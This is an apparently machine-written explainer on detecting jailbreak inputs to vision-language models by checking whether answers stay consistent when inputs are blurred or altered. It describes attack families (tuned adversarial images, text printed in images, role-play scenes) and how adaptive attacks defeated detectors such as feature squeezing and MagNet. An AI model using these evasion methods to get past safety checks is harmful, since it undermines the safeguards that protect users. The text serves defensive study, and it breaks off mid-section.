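# Detecting multimodal jailbreak inputs by altering them and checking whether the model's responses stay consistent

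## Jailbreaks through images and text, and what a detector has to decide

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak input is designed to get the model to answer such a request anyway, and it can work through the text, the image or both.

Consistency-based detectors try to catch jailbreak inputs by slightly altering the input, or rebuilding the image, and checking whether the model's outputs still agree. An ordinary question about a holiday photo should get much the same answer after the photo is lightly blurred. If the model gives harmful instructions for the original input but refuses after the blur, the original probably contained something that bypassed its safety training, and the detector flags it. A 2017 method called feature squeezing applied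 the same idea to image classifiers, before chatbots accepted pictures.

The approach assumes that alterations disrupt attack inputs more easily than harmless ones. How well this assumption holds depends on what a given attack relies on, and therefore on how images are fed into a language model.

### How a picture reaches a language model

Most vision-language models have three parts, according to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024). An image encoder turns the pixels into a compact set of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent what the picture shows. A connecting module translates those vectors into the form in which the language model takes in words. The language model then processes picture and text together and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability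 to every possible next token and normally picks one partly at random.

A model can refuse an input on one try and answer it on the next. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, sampled 100 answers to each instruction to estimate how often a model refused. A detector that compares answers will therefore find some disagreement even when the input is not an attack.

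Safety training shifts these probabilities. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they build a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The trained model strongly tends to refuse harmful requests, but refusal is not guaranteed.

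Most of that training used text. A vision-language model inherits its safety training from the language model inside it, as *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) explains, and that training does not automatically carry over to pictures. The clearest evidence comes from *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). Harmful requests written in a cipher of picture symbols succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.9% of cases, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent cipher in plain text. Both figures are on the high side because an attack counted as successful if any one of five tries worked. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) offers some evidence about the cause. It reports that open models answer harmful prompts more often when their internal representations of images lie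 further from their representations of text. This is a correlation, though the gap appears during pretraining and persists through later fine-tuning.

Pixels also suit an attacker better than words do. Pixel values can change by tiny steps, so an attacker who can compute how each pixel affects the model's output can adjust all of them at once to push the output toward what they want. Words don't allow such gradual changes. When Qi and colleagues ran the same search on images and on text, the text version took about 12 times as much computation. An attacker also has far more possible images than texts to choose from. In MiniGPT-4, one of the open models Qi and colleagues attacked, an image occupies 32 tokens. They estimated about $10^{362507}$ possible images, compared with at most $10^{128}$ ways to fill 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

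### Three families of attack

Some jailbreaks rely on optimised pixel changes. Qi and colleagues built one using an adversarial image, a picture whose pixels an attacker has tuned, often invisibly, to make a model give a wrong or harmful output. They tuned theirs to make the model more likely to produce a few dozen derogatory sentences, but it also made the model comply with quite different harmful requests that were not part of the tuning, including one for instructions for a murder. The effect appeared in three open models, and images tuned on one had some effect on the others. Because these attacks depend on particular pixel values, they are a natural target for a check that disturbs pixels. *StructBreak* (2026) states that such attacks often transfer poorly to other models and that ordinary preprocessing such as compression weakens them, but it makes this claim in its review of earlier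 work and provides no measurements.

Typographic attacks need no tuning and no access to the model's internals. The attacker puts the harmful request into the image as readable text and adds a harmless-sounding prompt beside it. FigStep, the best-known example, prints the request on a white background. These attacks rely on the model being able to read the text while its safety training is weaker for words in a picture than for words in the prompt. StructBreak and Azulay et al. both describe them as less effective against frontier models than against earlier ones. Typographic attacks pose a problem for consistency checks because legible text tends to stay legible under a mild blur.

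The remaining family of attacks disguises the request in a scene, a role or a puzzle. Liu and colleagues describe Visual-RolePlay, in which the image shows a dangerous character and the prompt asks the model to play that character. Other attacks present a harmful task as a flowchart. Azulay and colleagues replaced the harmful object in a realistic scene with an innocent one, leaving the surroundings to imply the original object. These attacks depend on the meaning of the picture, which a mutator (an operation that makes a slightly changed copy of an input, such as a blur or a rotation) is meant to preserve.

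Real attacks mix the families. Visual-RolePlay also prints text on its pictures, and HADES combines readable text, a generated harmful image and tuned pixel noise.

### The check, step by step

Consistency-based detectors differ a good deal in their parts but share a skeleton. Take an input $x$ and a set of changes $t_1, \dots, t_N$, one of which may be no change at all. The detector computes

$$y_i = f(t_i(x)), \qquad s(x) = D(y_1, \dots, y_N),$$

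and flags $x$ as an attack if $s(x) \ge \theta$. Here $f$ is whatever produces the outputs, $D$ is a number for how much those outputs disagree, and $\theta$ is the threshold.

Each symbol stands for a design choice. In *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), mutators make the changes, $f$ is the protected model itself, and $D$ measures response divergence, which is how much the answers to the changed copies (the variants) differ from one another. Other detectors use regeneration, which makes a new image from the input by removing noise or by redrawing it from a description, and compare the new image's representation with the original's. These detectors may not need the model's answer to the question.

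A low threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The threshold has to be chosen on data outside the test set, or the reported results will make the detector look better than it is. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), which proposes a different kind of detector, sets its threshold on a held-out portion of the training data.

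Agreement between the model's responses is harder to interpret than disagreement. If the model refuses every variant, its responses agree, even though the input may well be an attack. JailGuard has an extra rule that flags such inputs regardless of their divergence. The responses also agree if the model gives the harmful answer to every variant, so the divergence score stays low and the detector misses a working attack.

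Evaluations of these detectors differ in what they count as an attack. Zhang and colleagues counted only inputs that had been shown to succeed against the model they were protecting, because they considered failed attempts to have little significance for its security. Rethinking Jailbreak Detection did not exclude failed attempts. In its test on a newer model, JailGuard missed some attack images because the model refused most of the altered versions, so its answers hardly diverged. The paper grants that the model was safe in those cases. Both definitions are defensible, since a developer who wants to know who is probing the system will care about failed attempts, while one who only wants to stop harmful answers will not. But a detection rate measured under one definition is a poor guide to the rate under the other.

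### Detection and purification

A detector decides whether an input is an attack, and returns a yes or a no. Purification makes no such decision. It cleans the input, for example by removing noise from the image, and passes the cleaned version to the model to answer. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction between "discriminative" defences, which assign a binary label, and "transformative" ones, which steer the model towards a safe response.

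Mitigation and detection can use the same techniques. A denoised image can be given to the model in place of the original (purification), or a detector can compare the two images and flag a large difference. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence for text prompts, makes altered copies of the prompt and combines the answers into one response. To compare it with JailGuard, Zhang and colleagues turned it into a detector by searching its output for refusal phrases.

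A detector that wrongly flags a harmless input blocks the user, whereas with a purifier the user gets an answer about a slightly degraded picture, perhaps a worse answer, and no sign that the picture was changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can also collect the inputs a detector flags, study them and use them in further safety training.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a detector handles 1,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks. The figures are invented for illustration.

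| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless inputs (900) | 90 | 810 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly, here 89%, which is lower than the 90% that a detector would reach by never flagging anything.

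Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, receives 100 attacks among 100,000 harmless inputs, it still catches 80 attacks but raises 10,000 false alarms, so its precision falls below 1%. Test sets rarely contain such a small share of attacks. Zhang and colleagues used three harmless inputs for every two attacks, and Rethinking Jailbreak Detection used equal numbers while noting that harmless requests dominate real traffic. Precision measured on such mixtures is a poor guide to precision on a public service where attacks are rare. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better, provided that the test inputs resemble real ones.

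Rethinking Jailbreak Detection retested JailDAM, a detector that learns only from harmless examples, after adding harmless inputs from unfamiliar domains such as medical images. Recall fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 94.5%, but precision dropped from 94.9% to 56.9%.

All of these measures belong to one threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the score before anyone has picked a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting half:

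$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{attack}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{attack}} = s_{\text{harmless}}).$$

A value of 1 means that every attack outscores every harmless input, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. Below 0.5, harmless inputs tend to outscore attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested GradSafe-Adapt, a detector that uses the model's gradients, on five attacks against the open model LLaVA. It scored 1.0 on an attack that scrambles the request across text and image, but 0.056 on one that tunes image and text together, which means harmless inputs outscored those attacks about 94% of the time. Judged only by its average of 0.73 over the five attacks, the detector would seem mediocre but usable.

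AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs needs to know the recall at that threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall there.

### What the attacker knows

Detection rates also depend on how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems this way. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries and read the replies. A gray-box attacker is in between and might, for example, know a model's architecture but not its parameters. The pixel attack of Qi and colleagues is white-box because it needs the model's weights to compute how each pixel affects the output. FigStep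 is black-box. An attacker without access to a commercial model's weights can still tune an image on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one.

An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from their knowledge of the model. A static attack is made without regard to the detector, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector in order to evade it. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its white-box category, but it helps to separate the two when judging a detector. Qi and colleagues knew everything about the models they attacked but were not trying to evade a consistency check, so their images are static attacks against such a check. Conversely, someone with only query access to a chatbot could make an adaptive attack. They might learn that the chatbot blurs pictures and compares the answers, and look for a request that still works after blurring.

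JailGuard's main results come from a static set of attacks. Zhang and colleagues gathered existing attacks and verified that they worked against the unprotected model, so the results show how well the detector handles attackers who do not know about it.

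## Comparing a classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image: feature squeezing and MagNet

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes and outputs a probability for each one. A detector can therefore easily check whether two predictions are consistent by subtracting one short list of probabilities from the other. In 2017 two groups used this to catch adversarial images that made a classifier choose the wrong class. Their detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet, caught most of the attacks known at the time, but by the end of the year other researchers had built attacks that evaded both.

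### Squeezing an image

Digital images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue in *Feature Squeezing* that the excess gives attackers more opportunities. Their method removes some of the detail, so that many slightly different images become identical, and compares the classifier's predictions on the original and simplified images. The simplifying operations, called squeezers, serve the same purpose as mutators in later detectors.

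One squeezer reduces colour depth. A grey pixel normally takes one of 256 values, which needs 8 bits. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, reducing a pixel $x$ to $i$ bits means computing

$$x' = \frac{\text{round}\big(x\,(2^i - 1)\big)}{2^i - 1}.$$

At 1 bit, every pixel becomes either black or white. This suits MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, where most pixels are close to black or white. If an attack shifts pixels by up to 0.3, any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8 still rounds to the same value. This squeezing lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean digits from 99.43% to 99.33%. Colour photos lose more accuracy even with milder squeezing. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, cutting each colour channel to 4 bits lowered accuracy from 94.84% to 93.11%.

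Rounding does little against an attack that changes a few pixels drastically, since a pixel changed from black to white stays white. For these attacks, Xu and colleagues used spatial smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it, which removes isolated odd pixels and keeps the edges of objects. They also used a filter that averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

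"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" advises against purification, which means giving the classifier only the squeezed image and trusting its answer. An attacker who knows about the 1-bit filter could submit an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see plain grey, but the filter would turn it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wanted. Comparing the predictions before and after the filter easily detects this attack.

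### The score and the threshold

Let $g(x)$ be the list of class probabilities for image $x$, and let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be its squeezed copies. The score is the largest L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between the original prediction and the prediction on any copy:

$$s(x) = \max_j \sum_k \left| g(x)_k - g(x_j)_k \right|.$$

It runs from 0, when all the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of a different class afterwards.

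Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and ship. The probabilities below are invented, and each triple lists them in that order.

| Image | Original | Colour depth reduced | Smoothed | Distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo of a cat | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.04 and 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cat altered to pass as a dog | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.87, 0.03 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.16 and 1.66 | 1.66 |

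Smoothing exposes the altered cat, which colour reduction alone would have missed. An operator rarely knows which attack to expect, so it makes sense to run several squeezers and keep the largest distance. But a clean image's largest distance comes from whichever squeezer damages it most, so clean scores rise too.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so this step needs no examples of attacks. They chose a value that no more than 5% of the clean images exceeded. The thresholds were 0.0029 for MNIST, 1.1402 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 for ImageNet, which contains full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Squeezing hardly changes the prediction for a digit, but it moved the prediction for about one in twenty clean CIFAR-10 photos by more than half the length of the scale.

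### Detection rates by dataset and attack

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues took 100 images that the classifier got right and ran up to eleven attacks on each. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the squeezing, so these were static attacks. The researchers used half of the data to set the threshold and the other half to test it. The table gives recall for the best combination of squeezers on attacks that fooled the classifier. Ranges cover two ways of choosing the wrong class that the attacker aimed for.

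| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: one step, changing every pixel by the same small amount | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| BIM: many small steps of the same kind | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool: a minimal change that crosses into another class | – | 77% | 79% |
| Carlini–Wagner, keeping the largest change to any pixel small | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, keeping the total change small | 100% | 100% | 91–100% |
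| Carlini–Wagner, changing few pixels | 91–94% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| JSMA: large changes to a few pixels | 100% | 84–88% | – |
| **All successful attacks** | 98% | 85% | 86% |
| **False-positive rate** | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

Each figure for a single attack is based on about fifty images or fewer. The overall rates are probably somewhat too high, because Xu and colleagues picked the combination of squeezers that did best against these same attacks. The detector caught only 20–25% of the attempts that had failed to fool the classifier.

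On colour photos, far more FGSM and BIM attacks than Carlini–Wagner attacks got through, even though FGSM and BIM are older and cruder. Xu and colleagues suspect that the cruder attacks escape because they make larger changes, while the squeezers are best at undoing small ones. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), adds that simple squeezers work so well against Carlini–Wagner attacks partly because those attacks change an image as little as possible. This weakens the premise that adversarial images are brittle by nature, since much of the brittleness comes from the attacker trying to change very little.

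The follow-up also shows how much the detector depends on its classifier. With a single median filter and a CIFAR-10 classifier that classified only 78.3% of clean images correctly, the detector caught 95% of attacks but flagged 20% of clean images. Xu and colleagues blame the classifier, whose predictions were unstable on many ordinary photos. The threshold probably contributed too, since this time they chose it to maximise accuracy instead of capping false alarms.

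Stricter limits on false positives lowered recall considerably. When Xu and colleagues limited the false-positive rate to 0.40% on MNIST, recall fell from 98% to 79%. With a limit of 1.28% on CIFAR-10, it fell from 85% to 62%.

### MagNet

Squeezers are fixed formulas, but *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) simplifies images with a trained neural network. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a smaller representation and is trained to rebuild the original from it. Meng and Chen trained theirs only on clean images. They expected it to rebuild adversarial images less accurately, because those images don't fit the patterns it had learned.

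MagNet's simpler check never consults the classifier. It measures the reconstruction error, the distance between an image and its rebuilt version $ae(x)$:

$$E(x) = \lVert x - ae(x) \rVert_p.$$

The exponent $p$ determines how much weight the largest pixel differences get, and Meng and Chen used 1 and 2. They set the threshold on clean images, as in feature squeezing, to keep false alarms below a chosen rate.

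Some attacks change an image so little that the reconstruction error stays small. For these MagNet also compares the classifier's predictions on the image and on its reconstruction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $P$ and $Q$ as the two lists of probabilities and $M$ as their average,

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

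This divergence is 0 for identical predictions and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Treating the smoothed copies in the cat example as reconstructions would give 0.01 for the clean photo and 0.42 for the altered one.

When a classifier is very confident, a large change in its raw scores can barely affect its probabilities. Suppose the winning class has a raw score of 20 on the image and 10 on the reconstruction, and two other classes score 0 both times. The winning class then has a probability above 99.9% in both predictions, so the difference almost disappears. Meng and Chen therefore divide the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the winning class's probability is 79% on the image and 58% on the reconstruction.

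An image that passes these checks goes through an autoencoder again, and the classifier receives only the rebuilt version. This part, called the reformer, is a purification step. The detector tends to reject attacks that change the image a lot, and the reformer can often repair those that change it only slightly.

Meng and Chen counted a success whenever MagNet either flagged an attack image or classified it correctly after rebuilding it, so their figures are not recall. On MNIST, the success rate was above 99% for nine of the ten attacks and 92.0% for the other. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 76.3% to 100%. Some of these attacks were weak, and the mildest one on MNIST left the undefended classifier 96.8% accurate. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

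Xu and colleagues compared the detectors alone, at equal false-positive rates. On MNIST, MagNet caught 96% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 79%. On CIFAR-10, MagNet caught 50% and feature squeezing caught 62%.

These results all assume an attacker who does not know MagNet's parameters. Meng and Chen reported that an attacker who does know them can defeat it, and they thought any defence would struggle against such an attacker. They claimed robustness only against a gray-box attacker, who knows how they trained the autoencoders but not the resulting parameters. So that this attacker could not predict which autoencoder MagNet would use, they trained eight different ones and had it choose one at random as the reformer. Images tuned against one autoencoder almost always defeated it, but the classifier was right more than 90% of the time when MagNet used any of the other seven.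 When MagNet chose at random among all eight, accuracy was about 81%.

### Attacks that pass the check

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested feature squeezing against an attacker who knew both the classifier and the squeezers. This attacker wants an image that the classifier gets wrong in the same way with and without squeezing, because the score then stays low. He and colleagues measured how much the attacker had to change an image by its distortion, the straight-line distance between the original and altered versions with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

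Smoothing alone did not force the attacker to distort images more. On MNIST, images that fooled the classifier after a 3×3 median filter had an average distortion of 1.29, slightly less than the 1.38 needed with no defence. Colour reduction did force larger distortions, raising the average to 3.86 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10.

To beat the combined detector, He and colleagues optimised each image against the classifier with and without smoothing at the same time. Rounding colours gives an optimiser no usable gradient, so they left that squeezer out of the optimisation and checked whether candidate images passed it. They succeeded on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10 the attack images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for clean images, so the attacks were more consistent than clean images by the detector's measure.

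Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, beat MagNet under the gray-box conditions that Meng and Chen had chosen. They trained 32 autoencoders and looked for images that fooled the classifier through all of them while passing all the detectors. The images also worked against the defender's autoencoders, which had played no part in the search. Meng and Chen had assumed that an attacker could not feasibly mislead every autoencoder at once, but they had tuned each image against only one in their own test.

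| Detector | Dataset | Attack success | Distortion with no defence | Distortion with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 100% | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The rows for the two detectors are not directly comparable, because He and colleagues accepted any wrong class while Carlini and Wagner aimed for a randomly chosen one. The distortions are also only those each attack found, and may not be the smallest possible. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues needed less distortion to beat the combined detector (0.601) than to beat colour reduction alone (0.945). An image that passes the combined check should normally fool the colour-reduced classifier too, so 0.945 was evidently not the minimum.

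Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a purifier that rebuilds images with a generative network. Their attack images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before rebuilding and 5.8 after, so rebuilding an attacked image does not guarantee that it moves closer to the original.

Xu and colleagues disputed how much the attack on feature squeezing proved. They reran it against their newer MNIST detector, which had a threshold of 0.0029 instead of the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had used. The success rate fell from 100% to 68% when any wrong class counted, and to 44% and 24% for two specific wrong classes. Many of the successful images looked distorted or suspicious to a person. When Xu and colleagues capped the change to any pixel at 0.3, a limit considered reasonable in many papers, success fell to 1% for any wrong class and 0% for the two specific classes.

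They also tried making the detector unpredictable by randomly varying the cutoff between black and white. This cut the success rate of attacks with no cap on distortion from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who optimised against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, with even more visible distortion.

This is a fair defence for MNIST, but they ran the adaptive attack on no other dataset because they lacked an implementation of one of the colour-photo squeezers in a form the attack could use. MNIST is the easiest case for the detector because squeezing barely affects the classifier's predictions on clean digits, so the threshold can be tiny. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14 is nearly 400 times as high, so squeezing can change the predictions on an adversarial image much more without the detector flagging it.

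### Detectors that add noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019) and *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu and colleagues, 2019) each proposed a detector that kept the premise but replaced squeezing with random noise. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated both detectors and eleven other defences against adversarial inputs in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

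Roth and colleagues' detector works with the classifier's raw class scores and checks how far the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks when noise is added. With $z_i(x)$ as the raw score of class $i$ and $y$ as the predicted class, it flags the image if, for any other class $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[(z_y(x) - z_i(x)) - (z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta))\big] > \tau_{y,i},$$

where $\delta$ is random noise and $\tau_{y,i}$ is a threshold set for a fixed false-positive rate. A clean image whose lead slips from 8 to 7 scores 1, while an attack image whose lead drops from 12 to 3 scores 9.

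Tramèr and colleagues noticed that ordinary attacks fail this test for two reasons. Some attacks give the wrong class an abnormally large lead, which can shrink a lot under noise. Others stop as soon as the wrong class barely wins, so a little noise reverses the prediction. Roth and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack that stayed stable under noise, but it still produced abnormally large leads, and the detector caught most of the images.

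Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its raw scores matched those of an ordinary clean image from another class, so the lead was no larger than normal. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. Against the new images, the rate fell to 17%, or 10% for a version using ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also optimised the images over random noise, the detector caught none of them, so it flagged attacks less often than clean images.

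Hu and colleagues' detector checks that the prediction stays the same when noise is added. Attackers could pass this test by pushing an image deep into the wrong class, so the detector also counts how many attack steps it takes to change the prediction and flags the image if the number is too high. Tramèr and colleagues started from an attack image deep inside the wrong class and moved it back towards the original until it passed both tests. This cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images.

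Hu and colleagues had run their own adaptive attack, but it tried to satisfy four objectives at once. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one objective dominated the optimisation and the others had little effect. An adaptive attack may fail because it is poorly designed, so its failure does not show that a detector is robust. Almost all of the thirteen defences had come with an adaptive evaluation, but stronger attacks got around all thirteen.

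Tramèr and colleagues leave open the possibility that these techniques are useful. They think copying another image's raw scores would probably fail against a classifier trained to resist adversarial images, but they do not settle how well Roth and colleagues' check would work there.

### What carries over to models that answer in text

The disagreement that these detectors picked up was a side effect of how existing attacks made their images, and an attacker who knew about the check could remove it. The same argument applies to JailGuard, because it doesn't depend on the output being a list of class probabilities. JailGuard's recall on static attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect an attacker who tries to keep the answers consistent.

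Unstable predictions are also a problem for vision-language models, and probably a worse one. A classifier normally gives the same prediction each time it sees the same image, so any disagreement comes from the squeezing. A vision-language model's sampled answers vary even when the input is unchanged, which raises the scores of harmless inputs. The threshold then has to be higher to avoid flagging them, which makes it easier for an attack to pass.

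The specific attacks do not transfer so easily to chatbots. He and colleagues could work directly on the few probabilities that the detector compared. A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and a detector compares the meaning of whole answers, so the attacker has no short vector to match. The attacker would need an image that makes the model comply on most or all of the altered copies, which is likely to take much more computation and may require access to the model's weights. However, the answers may not have to match word for word as long as they mean much the same thing.

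The limit on distortion does not carry over either. Xu and colleagues' best reply to adaptive attacks was that the images which passed their detector looked wrong to a person. An altered photo of a cat only matters as an attack on a classifier if people still see a cat. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot supplies the picture themselves, so it can look like static and need not resemble any original. The extra distortion that feature squeezing and MagNet forced on attackers would therefore hinder them little.

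## Do optimised jailbreak inputs fail when they are slightly changed?

Consistency-based detectors for chatbots assume that attack inputs are less robust than harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues make the broadest version of this claim, saying it holds "regardless of the attack methods and modalities" because attackers build their inputs from elaborate templates or through long searches, so even a minor change may undo the effect. For image classifiers the claim was only partly true, since much of the brittleness came from attackers trying to change an image as little as possible. For jailbreaks it holds well for some attacks and badly for others.

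### What has to be true

Let $o(x)$ be the outcome for input $x$. For an attack, this is whether the model complies. For a harmless question, it is what the answer means. Let $t$ be a random change that leaves the meaning of the input alone in a person's eyes. The brittleness of $x$ is then

$$b(x) = P_t\big[\,o(t(x)) \neq o(x)\,\big],$$

and the premise is that $b$ is usually higher for attacks than for harmless inputs. An attack that fails under half of all changes is easy to spot if harmless answers change 2% of the time, and hard to spot if they change 40% of the time. Most papers measure only how often attacks survive, which covers half of the premise.

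A very brittle attack can still produce consistent responses, because the model refuses almost every changed version. If an attack survives each change independently with probability $p$, two variants have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 2% when $p$ is 0.01. JailGuard needs its separate rule for refusals to catch such inputs.

### Why optimisation might produce brittle inputs

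An optimiser searches for one input that works, without testing whether slightly changed versions also work. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known search method for jailbreak text, uses about 256,000 queries to find a single string that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish, so it has no meaning that could preserve its effect when a few characters change.

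For images, a linear approximation suggests that random noise should do little to disrupt an attack. Suppose each of $n$ pixel values has a similar influence $w$ on the output, upwards for some and downwards for others. An attacker who can change each value by $\varepsilon$ chooses the direction that helps the attack every time, so the effects add up to $n\varepsilon w$. Random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ pushes in both directions, so most of its effect cancels and about $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma w$ remains. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so noise with $\sigma = \varepsilon$ would shift the output by only about 1/388 as much as the attack does.

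Blur and JPEG compression instead smooth away fine detail. If the attack needs opposite changes in neighbouring pixels, smoothing cancels them out. The linear approximation predicts that blur and compression should weaken the attack more than faint noise does, but real models are far from linear, so we can't trust the predicted sizes of these effects.

The counterargument is that optimisation doesn't have to produce a brittle input. The optimiser only tests whether one input works, and similar inputs may or may not work too. An attacker can also change an image drastically, and can search for one that still works after the changes a defender is expected to make. If this is right, brittleness is only a tendency of existing attacks, and researchers have to measure it separately for each kind.

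### Optimised text

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on text and found that altering 5% to 20% of the characters in GCG suffixes cut their success rate by at least half at nearly every setting. Unaltered, the suffixes jailbroke two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, in 98% and 51% of cases. The alterations were inserting random characters, swapping scattered characters for random ones, or replacing a continuous block (a "patch").

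They also report that changing 10% of the characters reduces the attack success rate to below 1%, although they attribute this to insertions and patches in the text and to swaps in the figure's caption. This result is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which they used two copies of the prompt with 10% of the whole prompt altered and let a harmful answer through only if both copies produced one.

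| Model | No defence | Insertions | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Two copies cannot both succeed more often than one copy does, so a single altered copy must have worked on Vicuna at least 14% to 40% of the time. The suffixes are therefore very fragile, but less so than "below 1%" suggests. Patches disrupt the attack least, partly because they can miss the suffix. Vicuna's prompts average 179 characters, 106 of them in the suffix, so a block covering 10% of the prompt falls entirely on the request about a third of the time.

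SmoothLLM reduced attack success to below 1% on both models when it used more than six copies and random swaps. That figure is for the majority vote across copies, so it is weak evidence of what a single change does.

Robey and colleagues turned the observation into a definition. A suffix $S$ is $k$-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when $k$ or more of its characters differ:

$$\text{the attack with } S' \text{ fails} \iff d_H(S, S') \ge k,$$

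where $d_H$, the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. This makes it possible to calculate how often a random change breaks an attack. Take the average prompt in their Llama 2 tests, 168 characters with a suffix of 95, and suppose that $k = 5$. Swapping 5% of the prompt changes 8 characters, of which four or five usually land in the suffix, so the attack fails about half the time. Swapping 10% changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix, and the attack fails about 99% of the time. If the assumption holds, a small increase in the strength of the change makes a great difference.

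The assumption is strong because it requires every suffix that differs in $k$ places to fail and every suffix that differs in fewer places to succeed. Robey and colleagues call it a simplification, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for the same defence.

Attacks written in ordinary language held up better. PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a request until another model answers it, so its prompts are readable sentences. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. In its review of earlier work, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also describes character changes as effective against attacks like GCG but only moderately effective against attacks like PAIR. Language models, like human readers, can often still understand a persuasive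 paragraph with 5% of its letters wrong.

### Optimised images

Qi and colleagues tested their jailbreak images for MiniGPT-4 with DiffPure, a purification method. DiffPure mixes the image with random noise, which should drown the attacker's pattern, and then has a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) restore a clean picture. The noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

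with $x_0$ as the original, $\eta$ as random noise and $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ as the noise level.

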